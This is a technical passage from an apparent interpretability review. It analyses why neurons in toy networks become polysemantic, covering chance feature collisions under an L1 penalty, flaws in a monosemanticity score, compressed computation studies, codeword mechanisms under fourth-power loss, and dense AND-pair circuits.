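Once features have landed on the same neuron, the L1 penalty keeps them from separating. To move from one neuron to another without losing length, a feature must at some point have equal weights to both. At length 1, those weights are 0.71 each, and their absolute values add up to 1.41 instead of 1, so the loss has to rise by about 0.41λ along the way. The different arrangements of features are therefore in separate basins. Nobody has established this for the feature decoders of Jermyn and colleagues.

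### Counting the collisions

By symmetry, any two features have a probability of 1/k of having their largest starting weight on the same neuron, and those weights have opposite signs half of the time. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

N(N − 1)/2 × 1/k × ½ ≈ N²/(4k).

With 256 features, this predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. In a public discussion of the results, they added that every weight in these networks was zero or close to 1 or −1, so there was little doubt about which features a neuron represented.

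The formula works surprisingly well for the narrowest layer, given that it counts pairs of features instead of neurons. With 256 neurons, several features often start on the same one, so the 64 expected pairs would involve only about 40 neurons. But features that lose a malign collision settle elsewhere, and some of them join a feature of the opposite sign. We can include these by giving each neuron two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative. If 256 features fill the 512 places at random, with at most one feature per place, both places are filled on a quarter of the neurons, or 64 again.

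By the same reasoning, 128 neurons have one feature and 64 have none, so half of the features share a neuron and a quarter of the neurons go unused.

Adding neurons reduces this kind of polysemanticity slowly. With N features, the expected number of shared neurons falls to 1 only when the number of neurons, k, reaches N²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, one neuron per feature would be enough.

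Lecomte and colleagues have strong guarantees for the winner-take-all process when they ignore interference, but not for all three forces together. They can't yet predict how often the largest starting weight stays the largest when collisions affect it, though it is still the most likely to do so.

### A perfect score for two features

The monosemanticity score counts only positive responses, so a neuron that outputs 1 for one feature and −1 for another scores 1/1 = 1, even though it responds to both. A neuron that outputs −1 for its only feature scores 0 because it has no positive response, although it is monosemantic.

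In the layer with 256 neurons, these two errors would make the score useless:

| Features on the neuron | Expected number of neurons | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, with weight 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| one, with weight −1 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| two, with weights 1 and −1 | 64 | 1 | ½ |
| none | 64 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 128 neurons with a perfect score are polysemantic, and half of the 128 monosemantic neurons score 0, as the unused neurons do.

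The correction is to measure how far each feature moves the neuron's output in either direction:

r_i = max_j |h_i(F_j) − h_i(0)| / (δ + Σ_j |h_i(F_j) − h_i(0)|),

where h_i(0) is the neuron's output when no feature is active. Subtracting it also fixes the earlier problem with positive biases. For a ReLU neuron that is silent when no feature is active, the corrected score is the same as the original.

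The version that Jermyn and colleagues use for their absolute-value task doesn't work here. In a layer without an activation function, a neuron's responses to a feature at strengths 1 and −1 always cancel, so every neuron would score 0.

If the sorted activation map uses different colours for negative and positive values, it reveals when two features share a neuron with weights of opposite sign, because the neuron's row has two entries of opposite colours. Maximum cosine similarity also detects this, because a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 on two features has a cosine of only 0.71 in magnitude with either feature.

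### Would the effect survive in realistic data?

A reader objected that the result probably depends on the assumption that features never occur together. The reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons if each feature were active at random, independently of the others, and probably none if features were also common enough and training lasted long enough.

Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate in most cases. The reader found this plausible but wanted an experiment that varied how often features co-occur, which Lecomte and colleagues agreed would be worth doing.

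We can estimate the result of such an experiment. If two features with weights of 1 and −1 are both fully active, the neuron outputs 0 and both features are missing from the output, which gives a squared error of 2. As Shi and colleagues note for pairs with opposite directions, this requires both features to be active, which has a probability of ε² if they are independent, or one example in 4,096 at ε = 1/64.

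Features with the same sign interfere whenever either one is active, while features with opposite signs interfere only when both are. The push separating features with opposite signs is therefore weaker by a factor of about ε, and it can prevent sharing only if it acts before the winner-take-all process ends at around t = 1/λ. By this rough argument, co-occurrence should prevent most benign collisions if ε is much larger than λ, but have little effect if ε is much smaller. Longer training wouldn't help much, because once both features have settled on the neuron, the penalty blocks even a small first step towards another neuron.

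The reader's view and the paper's could both be right, for different strengths of penalty. The paper's point that unrelated features rarely co-occur doesn't settle the question, because a weak penalty gives even rare coincidences time to separate the features.

In other networks, co-occurrence can have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that features often active together cause polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders, which have to reconstruct their input accurately from a limited code. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their autoencoders recovered fewer features when some pairs often occurred together. More frequent co-occurrence would make chance sharing less likely but could encourage a different kind of polysemanticity.

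#### The role of the penalty

The same reader asked why the L1 penalty was needed. Without it, features could still share a neuron with opposite signs without increasing the loss, and the reader expected every neuron to respond to many features.

Lecomte and colleagues replied that every neuron would indeed have a nonzero weight for every feature, but that this would mean little. Without the penalty, the neuron axes are arbitrary, as in any linear layer. The penalty singles out these axes because rotating the weights changes the sum of their absolute values. In this network, the penalty therefore moves each feature onto a single neuron and keeps features that have landed on the same neuron from separating.

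This makes the model a poor guide to how common the effect is. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that few networks are trained with an L1 penalty, and that the penalty isn't the main reason neuron axes matter in modern networks. They suggest looking for similar winner-take-all dynamics caused by activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. A suitable L1 penalty made neurons more monosemantic in the feature decoders of Jermyn and colleagues, so the penalty doesn't always make features share a neuron.

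Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neural noise can also produce incidental polysemanticity, which suggests that the effect doesn't require a sparsity penalty. Noise was already known to act similarly to such a penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training networks to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead to specialised neurons that fire sparsely.

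Opposite-sign sharing also requires neurons that can output negative values, a limitation that is harder to remove. A ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias would output 0 for the second feature and lose it. The count of N²/(4k) therefore doesn't apply to the feature decoders. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, it would predict about 64 shared neurons.

Lecomte and colleagues think chance sharing could be harmless to the loss for other reasons. For example, if two features never occur in the same context, a network could use the context to tell which one activated the neuron. That could work with ReLU neurons too, but Lecomte and colleagues tested only sharing by sign.

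### Splitting a shared neuron

If polysemanticity results from chance, a small change during training might remove it without changing the network's design. Lecomte and colleagues propose the following procedure for a neuron that responds to two features:

1. Duplicate the neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same input as before.
2. Add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights.
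3. Train for a few more steps.

They hope each copy will then specialise in a different feature, but they propose this as future work and report no test of it.

The winner-take-all analysis suggests that it would work only about half the time in their own network. Because that network uses the same weights in both directions, the two copies need weights of 0.71 each for the first feature and −0.71 each for the second. Each feature then has two equal weights, which is the unstable balance described earlier. The noise makes one weight slightly larger, and that copy takes over the feature. But the two features have opposite signs and never occur together, so nothing makes them settle on different copies. If the noise is independent for each feature, they end up on the same copy with probability ½.

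Repeating the procedure on the neurons that remain shared would halve their number each time, from 64 to about 32 and then 16 in the layer with 256 neurons. If the features sometimes occurred together, the errors in those examples would push the features towards different copies, so the procedure should succeed more often.

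## Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, chance determined which features shared a neuron. In another toy task, 50 ReLU neurons must compute 100 functions, and whether features share neurons at all depends on how the loss measures errors. Three studies of this task, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, reached different conclusions about whether the neurons can compute all 100.

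### The original result

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed the task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They wanted a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation.

Each example has N = 100 features. Feature i is active with probability ε = 0.01, and its value xᵢ is then uniform between −1 and 1. The correct output for feature i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps each feature to a unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. A layer of k = 50 ReLU neurons takes the resulting vector as input and adds its output to it, and the transpose of the random matrix turns the sum into 100 outputs. This skip connection already carries xᵢ to the outputs, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(xᵢ).

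One neuron is enough to compute one ReLU, so the obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)². The feature is positive half the time, and x² then averages ⅓, so the mean error is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. The 50 features with their own neuron have no error, so the average loss across all 100 is 1/12 per active feature, or about 0.083.

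The trained network had a loss of about 0.06. Several neurons contributed to each output, and the network handled all 100 features about equally well. When one feature was 1 and the rest were 0, that feature's output was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 of the 1 they needed to add. The 50 neurons therefore seemed to compute all 100 functions imperfectly.

### Mixed inputs in the targets

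Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the skip connection. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the skip connection adds a little of every active feature to every output. For example, if the directions of features 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03 and feature 2 is 1, output 1 is too high by 0.03, and the neurons have to subtract it. What the neurons must produce is therefore

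ReLU(x) + Mx.

The mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries are the dot products with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target, with no skip connection, and reproduced the original results. They then ran three tests of whether the mixing caused the low loss:

- They set M to zero. The networks no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs.
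- They filled M with random numbers and varied their standard deviation from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose again.
- They trained a network with mixing and then continued training on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the level of the half-served solution.

The last test matters because the mixing might only have helped training find a good solution, which would then have persisted on clean data.

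Extra terms in the target can lower the loss, even though a network that serves only half the features and ignores the mixing would see its loss rise from 0.083 to about 0.117. A rough calculation shows how a different solution can benefit. Suppose that only one feature is active and positive, and that the incoming weights W₁ are never negative (most of the trained ones weren't). Every ReLU then passes its input through, so the network multiplies x by W₂W₁, where W₂ holds the outgoing weights. This matrix has rank at most 50 and should match I + M, where I is the identity.

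Without mixing, the target matrix has 100 singular values of 1. A matrix of rank 50 can match only 50 of them, and it loses the same amount whichever ones it keeps. With mixing, the singular values range from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the network can keep the 50 largest and lose only the 50 smallest. By this calculation, the loss should be about 0.064, close to the trained network's 0.06. For a symmetric random M, the loss should be lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.028, close to the turning point in the second test.

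The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that W₂W₁ preserved roughly the top 50 singular directions and strongly weakened the others, but they could not fully reverse-engineer the network. They constructed weights directly from M by factorising it into two thin matrices, one with no negative entries. This solution also had a loss below 0.083, but it had a higher loss and less sparse weights than the trained network.

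In the original study, Braun and colleagues suspected that their solutions depended less on sparsity than superposition should, but they tested each network only at the frequency it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested networks at other frequencies and found two kinds of solution, which explained the weaker dependence. Networks trained at frequencies below about 0.05 spread every feature over several neurons. Networks trained above about 0.2 gave half the features a neuron each and added a small positive offset to the other outputs, which imitates a bias.

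### Raising errors to the fourth power

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the designers of the task, suggested that a loss that punishes large errors more heavily might make 50 neurons serve all 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the skip connection, so nothing mixed the targets, and fed the features directly to the neurons:

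h = ReLU(W₁x), y = W₂h.

The networks have no biases, and the correct output is ReLU(x). Each feature is active with probability 0.02, so on average two of the hundred are active at once. Some networks were trained on the squared error and others on the fourth power of the error.

The standard deviation of the 100 features' errors divided by their mean shows how evenly a network treats its features. This spread is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. With squared error it was 0.999, so the networks handled 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and all 100 features had similar, small errors. The solution that handles only 50 features had a fourth-power loss about 28 times as high as the network trained on that loss. Adding the best offset to the ignored outputs only reduced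 this to 26 times.

Two features and one neuron are enough to show why the exponent matters. The neuron can serve feature 1 alone, or it can add up both features and send half of the total to each output. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, at strength 1:

| Arrangement | Errors when feature 1 is active | Errors when feature 2 is active | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
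| Neuron serves feature 1 only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron serves both | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 | ¼ |

Sharing replaces one error of 1 with four errors of ½. Raised to the power q, the four errors add up to 4 × (½)^q, which is 1 at q = 2 and less than 1 for any higher q. This matches the experiments, where even an exponent of 2.5 produced sharing.

The two arrangements tie under squared error, as they did in the four-feature example of Bricken and colleagues. Examples with both features active barely change this. At a frequency of 0.02, they make the loss about 0.25% lower with sharing than without it in this small network. So the calculation explains why higher exponents lead to shared neurons, but not why squared error leads so reliably to one neuron per feature, which may depend on the path that training takes.

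#### Smaller errors in more places

With 50 neurons, each feature's false signal can spread over 99 other outputs instead of one. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a lower limit on this leakage. If a linear readout recovers N features from k numbers, and each active feature appears at full strength in its own output, the mean squared leak into another output is at least

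(N − k)/(k(N − 1)).

For 100 features and 50 neurons this is 0.0101, so the typical leak is at least a tenth of the feature's strength. The networks trained on the fourth power multiply their outputs by 0.81, which lowers the typical leak to about 0.08.

We can estimate both losses from these numbers. For a feature of strength 1, the squared errors add up to 0.19² + 99 × 0.08², or about 0.7. The half-served solution averages 0.5, so it is better by this measure. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.006 if all the leaks are equal, and about 0.014 if they follow a bell curve. The half-served solution still averages 0.5, which is 90 times as much in the first case and 35 times in the second. The measured ratio of 28 is a little lower, probably because features sometimes occur together.

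Borobia and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed that the advantage depends on how error is measured. At a frequency of 0.01, the networks trained on fourth powers had a mean squared error of 0.00119, compared with 0.00083 for those trained on squares. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so it is not a better solution in general.

They also measured each feature's leverage, which, like capacity, describes how much of the layer's 50 dimensions the feature gets. The leverages add up to 50. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 after training on the fourth power, and from 0.009 to 0.994 after training on the square. This difference persisted in networks with 100, 200 and 400 neurons and twice as many features. However, an untrained random layer also divides its dimensions fairly evenly, so an even spread of leverage doesn't by itself show that a network has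 learned anything.

Training on fourth powers did improve on the random layer in another respect. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once with every feature still reliably detectable by some linear rule on the neurons' weighted sums. For features that are either 0 or 1, the limit was four in the 50-neuron networks trained on fourth powers and three in random ones. In the networks trained on squares, at least one feature wasn't reliably detectable even when it was the only one active.

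### A codeword for each feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could explain most of what the shared neurons do. The incoming weights fall into two separate groups, most near −0.02 and the rest near 0.34. When a feature is active and positive, the neurons with large weights for it fire, and ReLU sets the others to zero. The set of neurons that fire is the feature's codeword.

Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so one active neuron leaves about 11 features possible. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, so 100 features can easily have different codewords. Two random codewords of typical length would share only about 0.6 neurons on average, and the whole set of active neurons identifies a single feature.

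The researchers ran a swap test to check whether codewords identify features. They recorded how strongly feature i activated each neuron in its codeword, then placed those values on the neurons of feature j's codeword and set all other neurons to zero. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was that of feature j. So the choice of neurons, rather than their exact activations, determines which output is largest. The test was not very demanding, however, because the large weights differ from one another by only about a sixth.

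The outgoing weights undo the encoding. They are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of W₁, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Codewords overlap so little that the pseudoinverse is close to the transpose of W₁, so each output depends mainly on the neurons in its own feature's codeword.

#### Three numbers

This account leads to a very short description of the network. Given the codewords, it needs only three numbers:

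- the weight from a feature to each neuron in its codeword
- the weight from a feature to every other neuron
- the factor that scales the pseudoinverse

The trained network has 10,000 weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt it from its codewords and three fitted numbers, and the loss was only 1.13 times that of the original. They then replaced the codewords with ones they had designed themselves:

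| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |
| Designed, equal use of all neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Designed, equal use of all neurons, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |

Each replacement codeword has five neurons. To reduce the overlaps, the researchers repeatedly exchanged neurons between two codewords and kept each exchange unless it increased the sum of the squared overlaps. Large overlaps are especially harmful because they produce large errors, and the loss raises errors to the fourth power.

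The best of the designed codewords work as well as the trained ones, so nothing suggests that the trained network's choice is special. This is a useful check on the explanation, because if it worked only with the trained codewords, they might contain important information that the explanation leaves out.

#### What the description leaves out

The remaining 13% of the loss comes from details that the researchers only partly understand. When they let every incoming weight vary but kept the pseudoinverse readout, the loss fell to 1.05 times the original. When they kept two values for the incoming weights and trained the readout freely, it fell to 1.06 times. The loss reached the original level only when both the incoming weights and the readout were free.

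Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, and this relationship accounts for about 67% of the variation in the large weights. This may be because larger weights on those neurons would cause too much interference. But the best weights vary nearly as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so something else must also cause variation.

The readout seems easier to explain. Replacing the finished network's readout with a pseudoinverse raised the loss to 1.15 times the original, but a network that used a pseudoinverse throughout training reached 1.05 times the original. Most of the increase in loss from the replacement therefore arose because the incoming weights had adapted to a slightly different readout.

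Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions and got nearly the same codewords and losses. In a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the spread of the errors was 0.06, which again suggests shared neurons, but they did not check that network for codewords. Whether the same mechanism forms in networks with several layers is an open question.

### A low score with a clear mechanism

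The neurons in this network have very low monosemanticity scores. A neuron would score 1/11, or about 0.09, if it responded equally to 11 features and not at all to the other 89. The large weights vary somewhat, which raises the largest response relative to the sum, so the typical score is probably about 0.1. In the half-served network, the 50 neurons should all score close to 1.

The network that handles only half of its features looks like the better one to interpret if we compare only the scores. No average over neurons would reveal the missing features, but the sorted activation map would show them as 50 nearly blank columns.

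We can also use the map to find codewords by reading it by column. In the shared network, each feature's column has 5 to 7 entries, which make up its codeword. Reading by row is less helpful because each neuron has about 11 entries with no obvious connection, so labelling neurons one at a time would produce 50 confusing lists.

The highly polysemantic feature decoders of Jermyn and colleagues also have low scores, and nobody found their mechanism. A low score therefore means that a single neuron is the wrong unit to label, but we can't infer from it whether groups of neurons have a simple description.

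### Every neuron in every output

Shared neurons can also be much less selective than those in a code with 5 to 7 neurons per feature. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on a task defined by Hänni and colleagues. Each input feature is 0 or 1, and the network must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are active. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. Three features were active in each example, and the network usually had 1,000 ReLU neurons.

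After training, each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, apparently assigned at random. Typical values are 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other feature active, the groups respond as follows:

| Active features | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
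|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute the AND, the readout adds the average responses in the two outer columns, subtracts those in the two middle columns and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 when both features are active and 0 in the other three cases. Other active features disturb individual neurons, but much of the disturbance averages out because each group contains many neurons.

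A different pair of features divides the same 1,000 neurons into four different groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. A neuron with equal positive weights for 75 of the 100 features has a monosemanticity score of about 1/75, or 0.013. This is far below the scores in the codeword network, yet the table describes the mechanism almost completely. The same neurons can also compute other logical functions, such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is active and comes from a different combination of the four averages.

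The networks kept this arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give every pair its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain it. The training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Newgas also gave extra weight to examples in which one or both features of a pair were active, because pairs with neither active are much more common.

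#### Dense and sparse designs

Hänni and colleagues had proposed a sparser solution to the AND task. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1. With weights of 1, it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both of its features. The codewords of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim resemble this design because each neuron responds to only about a tenth of the features, but their network computes ReLUs of continuous values instead of ANDs.

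Newgas estimates the noise in each design's outputs. With s active features, the variance is roughly proportional to s²/k in the dense network and s/(√k · log²N) in the sparse one. The dense network is therefore better when few features are active and there are many neurons. Each of its neurons is noisier, but the readout averages over far more of them.

The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove, and it is a weak guide to networks of this size. In the sparse design, each neuron connects to each feature with probability log²N/√k. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the design wouldn't be sparse. The theoretical guarantee also concerns much larger problems. According to Shi and colleagues, the width it requires grows with log⁸N. For 100 features, that factor alone is about 200,000, while using one neuron per pair of features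 would take only 4,950.

Some of the structure may not matter much. When Newgas froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of outgoing weights appeared. Using two values instead of a continuous range improved the loss only by a constant factor. He did not explain why training arrives at these particular values and proportions. With 10 or more active features, the solution began to break down, and some networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features.

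### Two neurons that cancel

Low scores can also arise when separate computations share no neurons. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a small ReLU network to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. The network receives a first name and a last name, and should output 1 only if they belong to the same person.

The researchers first hand-built a solution that resembles a code, with six neurons each assigned to four athletes. A neuron has weights of 1 for the first and last names of its athletes and a bias of −1, so it fires only if both names are on its list. Each athlete activates three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates all three, while the false combination "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

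In a trained network with six neurons, some neurons did add up evidence in this way. Others formed pairs that worked by subtraction. Each first name gets its own number, and the matching last name gets its negative. If "Peyton" is 2 and "Manning" is −2, the sum is 0. If "Ruth" is −1, "Peyton Ruth" gives 1. One neuron computes ReLU of the sum and the other computes ReLU of its negative, so exactly one fires for each false combination and neither fires for a correct one.

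Two neurons of this kind can recognise any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name. The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons, using an activation function that lets a small part of negative inputs through. These networks reliably learned the subtractive solution when they started from suitable weights.

If the features are the 16 names, both neurons are polysemantic. With the numbers 1 to 8 assigned to the first names, each neuron would score 8/36, about 0.22. But together they measure a single quantity, the mismatch between the two names. Unlike a codeword, their output doesn't identify the athlete, because every correct name produces the same two zeros. A later layer that used the athlete's identity would have to get it from other neurons.
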